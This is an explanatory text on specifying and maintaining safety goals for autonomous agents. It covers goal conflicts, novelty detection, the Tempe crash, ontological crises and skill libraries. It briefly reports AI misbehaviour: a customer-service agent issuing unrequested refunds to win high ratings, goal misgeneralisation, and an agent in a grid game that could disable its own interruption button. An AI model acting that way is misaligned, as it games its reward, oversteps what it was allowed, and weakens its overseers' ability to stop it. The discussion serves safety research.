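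Van Lamsweerde uses a stricter definition, under which the system must be able to meet a goal without restricting itself more than the goal requires. Constant slow driving fails this test, since the distance goal allows full speed in an empty corridor. Van Lamsweerde lists five reasons why a goal may be unrealizable:

- The system cannot observe something the goal mentions.
- It cannot control something the goal restricts.
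- It would need to know the future.
- The goal is impossible to satisfy under some conditions.
- The goal sets a target with no deadline.

In the doorway case, the vehicle would need to know who was about to step out. Its designers could make it drive more slowly near doorways, or state an assumption about how people behave there and accept that the guarantee depends on it.

When Chakraborty and colleagues ran FRET's realizability check, they found a conflict that was not apparent from the sentences. One requirement made the robot confirm a command immediately if there was ambiguity or risk, but two others made it use several modes of communication first. Many other failures arose in the first moment of operation because nobody had specified the robot's starting state. However, the check crashed or ran out of time on some groups of requirements, and it did not account for probabilities. The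 team also checked each category of requirement separately, so they could have missed a conflict between a safety requirement and a communication requirement.

Goals can also be compatible most of the time and clash only in particular circumstances. Van Lamsweerde, Darimont and Letier (1998), in *Managing conflicts in goal-driven requirements engineering*, studied such conflicts. A *boundary condition* describes the circumstances in which the goals clash. Given the known facts about the domain, it has to meet three requirements:

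- The goals cannot all hold if the boundary condition occurs.
- Dropping any one of the goals removes the contradiction.
- The condition is not simply the statement that the goals fail.

Carvalho and colleagues give the example of a pump in a mine. If there is methane, the pump must be off in the next state, because running it could cause an explosion (□(methane → ○¬pump)). If the water is high, the pump must be on in the next state, to prevent flooding (□(high → ○pump)). The boundary condition is ◇(high ∧ methane), meaning that at some point the water is high while methane is present.

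### A stop signal in front of a fire exit

The same method applies to the vehicle's stop and exit goals. Suppose the vehicle is 1.5 m long and the exit is 1.5 m wide. The vehicle then overlaps the exit for 3 m of travel, which takes 2.5 seconds at a top speed of 1.2 m/s. If someone gives the stop signal during the first 0.6 m, the vehicle cannot clear the exit within two seconds, even if it could brake instantly. Let "deep" mean that the vehicle is in these first 0.6 m. The relevant domain fact is □(deep → □≤2 exit), and the boundary condition is ◇(stop ∧ deep).

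This meets all three requirements. After the signal, the stop goal requires the vehicle to be still at some point in the next two seconds. It will be in front of the exit throughout, so halting breaks the exit goal. Dropping either goal removes the conflict, since the vehicle could then drive on or halt where it was. The goals can also fail in other ways, such as when the vehicle ignores a signal in an open corridor, so the condition does not just restate their failure. The two-second limit causes the conflict, because without it the vehicle could pass the exit and halt later.

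If a person stays within 1 m, the distance goal limits the vehicle to 0.5 m/s, so it covers at most 1 m in two seconds. With 2 m of the overlap left, it cannot satisfy all three goals. Any two are compatible if the vehicle can change speed quickly enough, so checking the goals in pairs would miss this conflict.

The vehicle could avoid the problem by never passing a fire exit. But if the only route to a workstation runs past one, adding the delivery goal makes the whole set unrealizable, because a worker may give the signal at the wrong moment. The designers then have several options:

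| Resolution | Change | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Stop goal takes priority | Allow standing at an exit while a stop signal is in force and for a few seconds after its release | The exit may stay blocked |
| Exit goal takes priority | If the signal comes in front of an exit, halt only after clearing it | The vehicle may keep moving towards a person in danger |
| More time to halt | Change the limit from two seconds to three | Stops may take longer everywhere, and the conflict remains near people |
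| Prevention | Pass an exit only when nobody nearby could give a signal | Deliveries take longer, and someone may still appear |

Giving the stop goal priority is probably the safest choice. A vehicle that kept moving could injure someone immediately, whereas a blocked exit does harm only if people need it while it is blocked. The designers could reduce the remaining risk by adding a goal, such as calling a supervisor if the vehicle has blocked the exit for 30 seconds.

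Software can suggest such changes. ACoRe, a program developed by Carvalho and colleagues, searches for small rewordings that remove known conflicts. It found repairs for all 25 specifications they tested, and its best search methods reproduced three of eight repairs that people had written. For the mine, it can propose running the pump only when there is no methane, or switching it off for methane only when the water is not high. It ranks proposals by consistency, by how many conflicts they remove and by similarity to the original goals. These criteria don't account for whether a flood or an explosion would be worse, so people still have to choose.

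### What designers cannot foresee or express

Harel and colleagues raise the more basic objection that designers cannot write down everything they want. Designers will fail to foresee some conditions. They can foresee others but cannot describe them in current languages, and in still others it is unclear what the system should do. Even a single goal for a cleaning robot is hard to specify. The designers could describe the actions, the kinds of dirt or the final state of the room, but they would still have to cover moving small objects and the risk of breaking them. Harel and colleagues also imagine a factory vehicle that repeats its path so precisely that it wears out the floor, which no one had thought to forbid.

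The vehicle's exit goal shows how a formula can be satisfied without serving its purpose. A vehicle that crept back and forth in front of a fire exit would rarely be still, but it would block the door. Limiting the time it spends in the area would close this loophole, but someone would have to notice the problem first.

Harel and colleagues propose shared vocabularies of objects, properties and relations that developers can extend. The cart-rider type, for example, extended the distance goal to riders. This helps with new instances of an existing concern, but not with a new concern such as floor wear, which has no link to "person". For unexpected behaviour, they suggest programs that monitor a system and summarise actions not covered by its specification. They concede that automating this seems impossible without an adequate description of what counts as unexpected.

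Designers can also look systematically for ways a known goal could fail. Van Lamsweerde negates a goal and works back to the possible causes of failure. For example, a train might not stop at a stop signal because the driver is unresponsive, so designers add the goal of checking regularly that the driver responds. This method makes a list of goals more robust, but it cannot identify a concern that is missing from the list altogether.

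A system might learn such a concern from experience. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (Gallego, 2026) tested this with language models in five small grid games. Each game had a visible score and a hidden one that represented what the designer wanted. The model planned its moves, then saw the visible score and an unexplained warning for each dangerous step. After every three attempts it rewrote a short list of safety rules, the only thing it carried into the next round.

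In one game, a box blocked the direct path to the target, and pushing it into a corner could not be undone. The direct path earned 45 visible points but only 35 hidden points, while a detour earned 43 of each. The model learned that entering the box's square from the north was dangerous and entering from the west was safe. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the median number of warnings in the third and final round was zero in all five games. Results with Gemini 3 Flash were similar, though one run of a boat-racing game still produced 26 warnings. Both models also learned to avoid warnings in five text scenarios, such as migrating a database.

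Gallego argues that learning from the visible score alone makes agents less safe. In the boat race, Claude's median hidden score was 20 with fixed instructions but −10 when it revised its rules without warnings. Two details weaken this evidence. The agents read "No safety warnings" after every attempt, including dangerous ones, which falsely reassured them. Their visible score also fell, from 10 to −5, so they had not found a way to gain reward by acting less safely.

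The method needs someone or something to recognise danger. Gallego argues that recognising a dangerous action is easier than writing a rule against it. For instance, a safety officer could flag each blocked exit without defining "in front of". The warnings need not be perfect. When half of all safe steps triggered false alarms, the hidden score fell by 15% on average. It fell by 59% in a game where a forbidden shortcut carried a visible penalty only when a supervisor was present. Gallego did not test missed warnings, which could leave a hazard out of the rules. The agent also has to do something dangerous before it can learn to avoid it, which is acceptable in a simulation but not in a factory where people work.

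People can read the learned rules before adopting them, and engineers could translate them into formulas to check against the existing goals. Reviewers should look at what each rule forbids. In another game, one square sometimes froze the agent, and a button disabled this interruption. The agent learned that the button's square was "a dangerous hazard" and kept away from it. That rule would not stop the agent from disabling the interruption in some other way, but a reviewer who knew what the button did could write a goal that forbids disabling the interruption by any means.

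## Classifying new objects and situations before acting on them

A safety goal protects only what the system classifies under the goal's terms. Sifakis defines one part of an agent's state as its perception of the world, so a check on the agent's states is a check on what it perceived. As long as the delivery vehicle classifies cart riders as carts, its distance goal counts as satisfied and every later check passes. A proof that the planner never violates the goal could be valid and still fail to protect the riders. A shield, which blocks unsafe actions at run time, fails in the same way if it relies on the same perception to classify objects.

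### A procedure for unfamiliar items

Langley (2019), in *Open-World Learning for Radically Autonomous Agents*, describes an agent that compares observations with expectations, proposes causes for any mismatch, and revises only the knowledge responsible. One of Langley's examples is an underwater vehicle that meets unfamiliar kelp, which can foul its propellers. Diagnosis takes time, and the kelp may do its damage first. A system with safety goals therefore needs a temporary class for the new item while it investigates. For the cart rider, the whole procedure might run as follows:

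1. The vehicle detects that the rider does not fit its existing classes well.
2. It assigns the most cautious class compatible with the evidence, here "person", and slows down accordingly.
3. It gathers evidence by recording the rider from several angles and asking a supervisor what it has seen.
4. The supervisor fixes the class by approving a new type, "cart rider", with a link to "person".
5. The vehicle reclassifies the objects in its recorded cases and evaluates the safety goals on them again.

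"Most cautious" needs a definition, because a class can be cautious for one goal and not for another. Let C be the set of classes that the evidence has not ruled out, and A(c) the set of actions that the safety goals allow near an object of class c. The vehicle may take only actions that are in A(c) for every c in C. If the object could be a cart or a person, the vehicle is limited to the actions allowed near a person. If it could be a person or a runaway trolley, the vehicle may have to halt for a person but move away from a trolley, so no action is left. The designers then have to rank the goals, as they did for a stop signal in front of a fire exit.

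The last step identifies past violations that the misclassification hid. Suppose the logs contain 300 passes of carts, 40 of the carts had riders, and the vehicle passed 38 of those riders too fast and too close. The judgement on those 38 passes changes from "kept" to "broken", and the strategy behind each one needs review. Changes from "broken" to "kept" call for more suspicion. If the vehicle learned the class "dummy" from a first-aid drill and then classified a motionless worker as one, the distance goal would no longer cover that worker, even though nobody had edited the goal. To rerun old cases, the vehicle must keep sensor data as well as labels, because nobody can tell from the label "cart" alone whether the cart had a rider.

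### Setting a threshold

An ordinary classifier assigns every item to one of its known classes. *Open-set recognition* adds the option of rejecting an item. According to the survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), such a system must classify known items correctly and detect unknown ones. It computes a score s(x) for how strange an item x looks and compares the score with a threshold τ. Under the rule given in *Open Horizons* (2025), the system chooses the most likely class if s(x) ≤ τ and answers "unknown" otherwise. The score may be based on the classifier's lack of confidence, for example, or on the item's distance to stored examples.

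*Conformal prediction* is a way of choosing τ that limits false alarms. Suppose the vehicle has 199 recordings of carts without riders, which its engineers kept out of the classifier's training. Each has a score for how unlike a cart it looks. The engineers accept a false-alarm rate α of 5%, so they sort the scores and take the one in position

⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ = ⌈200 × 0.95⌉ = 190,

where n is the number of recordings and the brackets mean rounding up. Say the 190th smallest score is 0.62. The rider scores 0.71, so the vehicle rules out "cart".

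The method works because a new cart, if it comes from the same source as the recorded ones, is equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the combined ranking. Only ten of those places lie above the 190th recorded score, so the new cart has a 5% chance of scoring above it. The vehicle can repeat the test for each class, using recordings of that class. The classes it does not rule out form the set C in the procedure above. If it rules out every class, the object is unknown and the vehicle should apply the restrictions of all its classes.

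The guarantee limits how often the vehicle wrongly rejects carts, but not how often it wrongly accepts riders, since nobody has recorded any riders yet. It also fails if conditions change, for instance when the factory installs new lighting. Because the 5% rate applies to each object, a vehicle that passes 400 ordinary carts a day would raise about 20 false alarms. Reducing α to 1% would cut these to about four, but the higher threshold would cause the vehicle to mistake more riders for carts.

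### How well detectors find new things

New things are much easier to detect when they look nothing like familiar ones. Researchers distinguish near novelty, which *Towards Open World Detection* (2025) describes as unseen classes that are semantically similar to known ones, from far novelty, which differs substantially in content or setting. The cart rider is near novelty because the sensors mostly pick up the cart.

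In *TriScore*, Gursoy and Mansard (2026) compared 16 detectors on four image classifiers, using thresholds that caught 95% of the novel images. On the classifier Swin-T, a detector called CADRef wrongly flagged 20% of familiar images when the novel images were nature photographs very different from the familiar ones, and 82% when the novel images were more similar to them. No detector was best on every classifier. SCALE was best on one, where it ranked a novel image as stranger than a familiar one in 88.9% of pairs, but it did so in only 67.0% of pairs on another classifier. Guessing would give 50%. Engineers who replace the vehicle's classifier should therefore test the detector again.

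Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, instead set the threshold so that the system accepted 95% of familiar images, then tested it on 655 images that belonged to none of the 1,000 known classes. Every combination of model and detector accepted at least 51% of these as familiar. Among classifiers trained on the known classes, the lowest rate was 64.4%, and the weakest classifier accepted 80.2% even with the most suitable of 21 detectors. These images are unusually hard because they came from the benchmark's own validation set, where people had originally given them a known label by mistake. The figures therefore show the risk from new objects that closely resemble known ones, but they don't estimate the error rate for everything a vehicle will meet.

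Benchmark scores can also overstate a detector's performance, because developers often tune a detector on samples of the same novelties they later test it on. *Dataset identity, not novelty* (Lee and Kang, 2026) compared this practice with a stricter test that kept one whole dataset of novelties out of the tuning.

| Detector | Familiar images | Usual test | Unseen dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extensively tuned | CIFAR-100 | 94.5% | 74.7% |
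| No tuning | CIFAR-100 | 80.8% | 80.8% |
| Extensively tuned | ImageNet | 98.9% | 91.7% |
| No tuning | ImageNet | 89.1% | 89.1% |

The percentages are again the share of pairs the detector ranked correctly. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small images, tuning made the detector worse at finding new kinds of novelty, because it had mostly learned to recognise the datasets it was tuned on. Tuning a single number on a separate validation dataset did not cause this problem. Engineers who stage ten kinds of novelty for the delivery vehicle should therefore keep some kinds out of the tuning entirely, instead of holding back a few pictures of each.

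The same caution applies to road tests. Genilotti, Stropeni and colleagues (2026), in *AD4AD*, found that eight methods for spotting unfamiliar objects transferred well to driving scenes, but the scenes were synthetic. Runwal, Gajare and colleagues (2026), in *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles*, trained a pixel-based detector that separated damaged roads from clean ones almost perfectly. But the two sets of pictures came from different cameras and places, and Runwal and colleagues concluded that the detector had learned this difference rather than what damage looks like.

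Their main proposal addresses new situations made up of familiar objects, such as traffic lights on the back of a truck. A model that handles both images and text checks the road once or twice a second and can hand control to a fail-safe system. In a test on road damage, it found 47% of the damaged roads, and 83% of its alarms were correct. On video, one compressed version found only 10.6% of the anomalies. Such a monitor might detect that a crowded corridor differs from ordinary traffic, but at these detection rates it could only supplement other protection.

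Some failures happen before a system applies any threshold. *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025), a benchmark for detecting unknown objects, separates objects that a system mistakes for something familiar from those that it overlooks. A rule about strange objects cannot help with an object that perception never detected. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) argues that a perception model can overlook objects when it focuses on an assigned task, such as following the lane.

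A system that keeps learning can also become worse at detecting unknown objects. Li (2026), in *A Closer Look at In-Distribution vs. Out-of-Distribution Accuracy*, examined four methods by which image classifiers update themselves on incoming data and found that they did not fully keep unknown classes out of the updates. If the delivery vehicle mistook riders for carts and trained on them, its cart class would come to include riders, and it would be less likely to flag later riders as unfamiliar. Items under a temporary class should stay out of training until someone has settled the class.

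### The Tempe crash

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed how the car had classified her. The car ran the same fixed software version as Uber's other cars of that model and was not modifying itself, but the case shows how unstable classification can undermine a safety response.

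| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and other | Switching between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
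| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The sensors detected her in good time, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it changed her classification, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object, so it had no movement from which to predict that she was crossing. Even a correct classification might not have been enough, because the software could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk only by tracking them consistently.

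The car's software was less cautious with objects it could not identify than with those it could. It classed unidentified objects as "other", gave them no likely destination, assumed that they were stationary, and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path.

The software detected the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, too late for the car to stop within its braking limits. It also waited one second before braking, a delay Uber had added because it was worried about false alarms. A rough calculation from the limits in the NTSB's report suggests that the car needed about 42 m to stop from its speed of 45 mph. When the software first classified the woman as a bicycle, 2.6 seconds before impact, she was about 48 m away. A rule that treated the object as a person who might be crossing would have left the car enough room to stop at that point, and more room earlier.

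Classification was one of several failures. The operator, who was supposed to take over in an emergency, was looking down towards a phone streaming a television show. Uber had also switched off the car maker's emergency braking, and the NTSB criticised Uber's safety culture. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its class changes, allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere, and brake even when a collision is unavoidable.

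The delivery vehicle should therefore keep its measurements of an object, such as position and speed, when the object's label changes. It should also require stronger evidence to move an object out of a cautious class than to put it in one, so that an object that looks like a cart one moment and a person the next is still treated as a person. Uber's worry about false alarms was legitimate, but a cautious class can make the vehicle slow down early, when doing so has little downside, instead of triggering an emergency stop.

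### When learning replaces the goal's vocabulary

The cart-rider type extended the vehicle's vocabulary and left "person" in place. Learning can also replace the whole model in which designers wrote a goal. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls the result an *ontological crisis*, where an ontology is the agent's model of its environment. For example, designers might give an agent the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature and define temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent then adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, it can no longer tell from the definition which states meet its goal.

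De Blanc rejects the obvious solution of defining the goal by the agent's own sensor readings, which stay the same when the model changes. He argues that designers care about the world outside the agent, and that an agent might manipulate a signal that only represents that world.

De Blanc proposes translating the agent's goal from its old model, O₀, to its new one, O₁. The goal is a function U that gives each state of O₀ a value. The agent looks for a mapping φ that turns each state of O₁ into a probability distribution over the states of O₀. The value of a new state is then the average of U over the old states, weighted by the probabilities φ assigns to them. A second mapping, written φ⁻¹ although it need not be an exact inverse, goes from O₀ to O₁.

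The two mappings should allow each model to simulate the other. To predict the effect of an action x, the agent can translate a new state into old terms, apply the old model's prediction T₀ˣ, and translate the result back. This should match the new model's own prediction:

φ⁻¹ T₀ˣ φ ≈ T₁ˣ

The same should hold in the other direction, and both models should predict similar sensor readings. A search program adjusts the mappings to minimize the total mismatch.

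de Blanc tested this on an agent in a corridor. The agent believes that the corridor has four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end, then discovers that there are five. In the best of ten runs, the program matched the two ends with each other and split the new middle position about equally between the two old inner ones. Only the right-hand end kept the value 1, so the agent still headed there, as intuition suggests it should.

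De Blanc acknowledges that the method is ad hoc. It works only for models with a finite number of states, becomes impractical for large ones, and assumes that the agent's sensors and possible actions stay the same. A further problem for safety goals is that the method matches states by how they behave and what the sensors report. A cart with a rider accelerates and turns much like any other cart, so the best match for "cart rider" may well be "cart". The possibility of someone getting hurt makes little difference to the vehicle's predictions, but it is the reason for the distance goal. Averaging is also risky, because if the mapping assigned the rider equally to "cart" and "person", a close pass would count as half a breach. A safety goal should instead use the worse of the two interpretations.

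Later discussion also raised the objection that the new model may make distinctions the old goal did not cover. For example, an agent may prefer to be as far as possible along a line of ten positions, then discover that each position is really ten smaller ones. The translated goal may not rank those smaller positions. The designers have to supply some preference about how to extend goals, such as favouring smooth changes in value. Some critics doubt that the agent needs to compute a mapping from scratch, since the evidence for a new model usually shows how it relates to the old one. Others question whether an agent of this design would have a crisis at all. If its beliefs and goals share one fixed vocabulary, it would keep that vocabulary and either describe every discovery in it or become increasingly confused.

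In the early 2020s, Stuart Armstrong and colleagues developed a different approach called *concept extrapolation*. The agent looks for several ways to extend a concept that all fit its past experience, instead of committing to one translation. When these interpretations conflict, it acts cautiously or asks a person. For the delivery vehicle, "anything shaped like someone walking" and "anyone who could be hurt" both fit every person it had met before the first rider. They conflict over the rider, so the vehicle asks. This resembles the cautious default above, but applies to the meaning of a goal instead of the label on an object. Concept extrapolation depends on the agent thinking of the right alternatives, and on someone being available to answer before it has to act.

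### Correct classes and the wrong aim

A system may classify everything correctly and still pursue the wrong goal. In *goal misgeneralisation*, a learned strategy remains competent in a new situation but pursues a goal its designers did not intend. This usually happens because the intended goal and another goal called for the same behaviour during training. Suppose every workstation that received deliveries had a green lamp. The vehicle might learn to drive to a green lamp rather than to a workstation. It would then navigate smoothly to a storeroom and unload there if someone had moved a lamp into it.

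In the standard demonstration, Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level (*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2022). When they moved the coin, the agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end, often passing the coin without collecting it. Placing the coin at random in a small share of the training levels made the failure much less common. The same year, Shah, Varma and colleagues described a similar failure in a language model. The prompt contained worked examples in which the model's output included questions about the values of unknown variables before it evaluated an expression. Given an expression with no unknown variables, the model still produced a needless question.

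Novelty detection offers little protection, because the coin, the walls and the obstacles are all familiar. Only their arrangement is new, and the agent handles it easily. Testers have to separate the features that always occurred together, by moving the coin or the lamp, to see which one the strategy follows.

Researchers have since looked for training methods that find such cases automatically. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues trained agents more often on levels where they fell furthest short of the best achievable result. The agents then train on levels that separate the intended goal from the mistaken one, even if those levels are rare. In small grid worlds, this made agents more robust to goal misgeneralization than training on randomly chosen levels did, but it did not always prevent it.

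Language-model agents can now acquire the same fault after deployment, without any change to their weights. The customer-service agent that Shao and colleagues studied issued unrequested refunds competently, but it did so to get high ratings. An admission check that tested only whether the agent had classified the request correctly would have missed the problem.

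## Comparing a new strategy with the stored ones

Once the delivery vehicle can distinguish a shift change from ordinary traffic, it can identify which stored strategies a new one might conflict with. Two strategies *conflict* if, in some situation where both apply, they require incompatible actions, they together need more of a resource than is available, or one destroys a condition the other needs.

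Waiting in the marked bay and rerouting demand incompatible actions, because after 30 seconds the vehicle cannot both stay and leave.

As an example of a resource conflict, suppose the vehicle has 12% of its charge left. Waiting with its sensors on takes up to 4%, and the rest of the delivery takes up to 9%. The battery has enough charge for either one, but perhaps not for both.

Suppose the library also contains a strategy for putting empty crates in the nearest marked bay ten minutes before a shift ends. That strategy finishes before the crowd arrives, so it never applies at the same time as the bay wait. But the crates stay in the bay, which makes the bay wait's precondition "bay free" false. To find this conflict, the system has to compare one strategy's effects with the other's preconditions.

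Two strategies can differ without conflicting. The shortest-corridor and reroute strategies choose different routes, but the 30-second limit determines which one the vehicle follows. Two strategies for the same job can also coexist harmlessly. *One Skill Too Many* (2026), a study of coding agents, distinguishes substitution, where the agent uses one skill instead of another, from interference, where it uses the intended skill but the result still changes. In one in five runs, the agents used a similar skill instead of the installed one, yet they completed as many tasks as before. However, if only the displaced skill contained a safety precaution, completion rates would not show that the precaution had been lost.

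Conflicts between written instructions can also vary in severity. *SkillFusion* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes hard conflicts, where two instructions require incompatible actions at the same decision point, from soft ones, such as the conflict between a preference for concise code and a preference for extensive comments.

### What to give up when beliefs clash

Logicians have studied a related problem since the 1980s: what to give up when new information contradicts old beliefs. The dominant theory, AGM, takes its name from Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) explains, the theory represents beliefs as a set of sentences, K, that includes everything that follows from them. It defines three operations:

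- Expansion, K + p, adds the sentence p and removes nothing.
- Contraction, K ÷ p, removes enough that p no longer follows.
- Revision, K ∗ p, adds p and removes whatever would contradict it.

Revision combines the other two, since K ∗ p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p.

Suppose the vehicle believes that the alcove has no exit and that waiting is allowed in any alcove without an exit. These beliefs imply that it may wait there, but a supervisor then tells it that it may not. Deleting the conclusion is not enough, because it still follows from the other two beliefs. AGM uses the largest subsets of K that do not imply the conclusion. One keeps the belief that the alcove has no exit, and the other keeps the rule about waiting. A selection function picks the best subsets, and the vehicle keeps the beliefs common to all of them.

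The vehicle can choose using *entrenchment*, a ranking of beliefs by how useful they are for inquiry and decisions. General laws usually rank above single facts. The vehicle would therefore keep the rule, drop the map entry and correctly infer that the alcove has an exit.

Two of these ideas carry over to strategies. A system should change no more than the conflict requires, and it needs a ranking of what to give up last, with the safety goals at the top. Other parts of the theory fit badly, such as AGM's requirement that new information always be accepted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this postulate the most controversial of the six basic ones for revision, and later models allow an agent to reject some inputs. A strategy library needs that option because a new strategy may be one the system should reject, like the alcove wait.

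A contradiction also does less damage in a strategy library than in a belief set. An inconsistent belief set implies every sentence, so it is useless until someone repairs it, whereas a library with two conflicting strategies works normally until both apply to the same situation. Engineers can often resolve the conflict by narrowing the conditions under which one strategy applies, without removing either.

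The most disputed postulate, recovery, requires that removing a belief and then adding it back restores everything lost with it. In one counterexample, a reader learns from a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then finds out that the book is a novel and stops believing that she had a child. If a reliable source later confirms that she did have a child, the reader still should not conclude that she had both a son and a daughter. There is a stronger reason for caution with strategies. If engineers withdraw a map and the strategies that relied on it, then reinstate the map a year later, they should test the strategies before restoring them, because the corridors may have changed.

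### Recording why a strategy is there

AGM describes what a sensible revision looks like, but a working system also needs to find the beliefs responsible for a contradiction. In 1979 Jon Doyle described a *truth maintenance system*, a program that stores each belief with the reasons for it. A reason can list beliefs that must be present and others that must be absent. If a reason stops holding, the program withdraws any belief left without a valid reason. When it finds a contradiction, it traces the recorded reasons back to the underlying assumptions and withdraws one.

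The recorded reason for the alcove wait might require both the belief that the alcove is an empty recess and the absence of any report of a door there. A report of a fire door would invalidate the reason, and the strategy would drop out of use even if nobody remembered it. The dependency entries in a strategy's record allow the same automatic withdrawal. The method cannot trace a dependency that nobody recorded, and it detects a contradiction only if a rule states that the two beliefs are incompatible.

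Designers of belief-desire-intention agents, which choose from a library of plans, had to deal with plans that interfere with each other when run at the same time. In the early 2000s John Thangarajah, Lin Padgham, Michael Winikoff and colleagues had such agents summarise in advance what each goal requires, separating what every plan for the goal needs from what only some plans need. Say that waiting uses between 1% and 4% of the vehicle's battery, and delivering uses between 6% and 9%, depending on the route. The vehicle can always do both if it has at least 13% left, and it can never do both with less than 7%. At 12%, it depends on the route, so the agent can choose a short one or deliver first.

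The agents treated conditions in a similar way. If one plan relies on a condition such as "bay free", the agent holds back any other plan that would make the condition false. The vehicle would put its crates somewhere else, or leave them until after the shift change. This requires knowing each plan's preconditions and effects. Designers can declare these for the plans they write, but a learned strategy may arrive as a paragraph of advice that doesn't state them.

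### Skill-V

Ma and colleagues address this gap with Skill-V, which gradually adds checkable conditions to skills written in ordinary language. Each skill has a four-part record:

| Part | Content | Effect of a revision |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | What the skill is for, with protected constraints | The constraints must stay word for word |
| Procedure | Steps for the agent to follow | May change |
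| Rubric | Applicability conditions and weighted criteria | May change |
| Versions | Version numbers and the cases behind each change | A new version replaces the old one |

The criteria cover required steps, forbidden behaviour, preconditions, postconditions and when to stop. A program checks them by searching the task, the agent's actions and its observations for patterns. It ignores the agent's reasoning, so a step the agent planned but never took does not count. The program then pools the criteria from all the skills that apply to a run and divides the weight of those met by the total weight. A run passes if it scores at least 0.7 and violates no criterion marked as hard.

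Skill-V updates its skill library in two ways. When the agent fails, a language model examines up to five failed runs and proposes new skills. When the rubric and the actual outcome disagree, the language model proposes revisions to existing skills. The rubric may be too permissive if a failed run passes it. In one case, the agent passed after collecting one object when the task required two, so the revised rubric counted distinct objects. A rubric that fails a successful run may be too strict. For example, one skill treated two identical actions in a row as a loop, and the revision raised the limit to three.

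New skills get much less scrutiny than revised ones. The agent can use a new skill immediately, before the skill has any executable criteria. To avoid duplicates, the language model that proposes the skill sees the titles of existing skills, but only the titles, so it does not compare their content. Under this procedure, the delivery vehicle could add "wait in an alcove" because no stored strategy had that title, and use it at the next shift change.

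Revisions have to meet three conditions on a stored sample of earlier runs. The revised rubric must not disagree with the outcomes more often, must not reject a larger share of successful runs, and must not have lower balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of successes it passes and the share of failures it fails. The sample must also contain runs to which the revised rubric applies. If a revision alters a hard criterion, at least one of the three measures must improve. An invented sample of 12 successful and 8 failed runs shows how this works:

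| Rubric | Successes passed | Failures passed | Disagreement | Successes rejected | Balanced accuracy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 10 | 4 | 30% | 17% | 67% | |
| Stricter | 9 | 0 | 15% | 25% | 88% | Refused |
| Looser | 12 | 5 | 25% | 0% | 69% | Meets all three |

The stricter rubric would catch every failure, but it does not qualify because it rejects one more success. The looser one qualifies even though it passes one more failure. That may suit a household game, where the point is to keep useful strategies. If some of the failures breached a safety goal, the conditions would need to forbid any increase in the number of failures that pass.

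When the agent starts a task, Skill-V retrieves skills with similar wording, then uses the stored conditions and a language-model judge to remove those that do not apply. The judge removes a skill only if it is at least 80% confident, so doubtful skills stay, which again favours usefulness over caution.

Ma and colleagues tested the system with a 7-billion-parameter model that they trained by reinforcement learning while the library developed. In ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-based world, it succeeded 95.3% of the time, compared with 77.6% for a similar model trained without skills. A rival system, Skill1, reached 97.5% but stored 5,000 skills to Skill-V's roughly 200. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, Skill-V had the best results of the methods compared, with a success rate of 85.9%. Removing parts of the system lowered its ALFWorld score considerably:

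| Version | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Library never changes | 73.4% |
| Adds skills but never revises them | 68.8% |
| Adds skills and revises them only after failures | 67.2% |
| Accepts revisions without checking earlier runs | 75.0% |
| Retrieves skills by similarity alone | 71.9% |
| Checks stored conditions but has no language-model judge | 89.1% |
| Full system | 95.3% |

Adding skills without revising old ones did worse than leaving the library alone. All but one of the incomplete versions also did worse than the model trained without skills, so a badly maintained library may be worse than none. The system accepted ten revisions with the check on earlier runs and 46 without it, and nine of the 46 worsened at least one of the three measures. Ten revisions among 150 added entries probably don't explain the whole gap of more than 20 points, and the figures have no error margins. Training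 the model alongside a changing library may have amplified small differences. In a cleaner comparison, Ma and colleagues kept the trained model fixed and changed only its library. The model succeeded in 78.6% of tasks without skills, 89.0% with the initial library and 95.3% with the final one.

Skill-V does not compare skills with each other directly. If one skill had a hard criterion to stay in the bay and another had one to leave, every run would fail at least one of them, including successful runs. Both rubrics would then look too strict, and the system might relax either one. It also cannot delete a skill, so if a skill was flawed from the start, the system can only keep narrowing its use.

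### Measuring interactions and merging duplicates

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SkillSmith*, measure how skills affect each other. Their model gives each skill i a value uᵢ of its own and each pair an interaction term βᵢⱼ. If pᵢ is the chance that skill i is active, the expected value of the library is

U = Σ uᵢpᵢ + ½ Σ βᵢⱼpᵢpⱼ,

where the second sum covers all i ≠ j. A negative β means that the two skills do worse together than their separate effects would suggest. Suppose the vehicle makes 60% of its deliveries on time with neither the bay wait nor rerouting, 75% with the bay wait alone, 72% with rerouting alone and 58% with both. The interaction is 58 − 75 − 72 + 60 = −29 percentage points.

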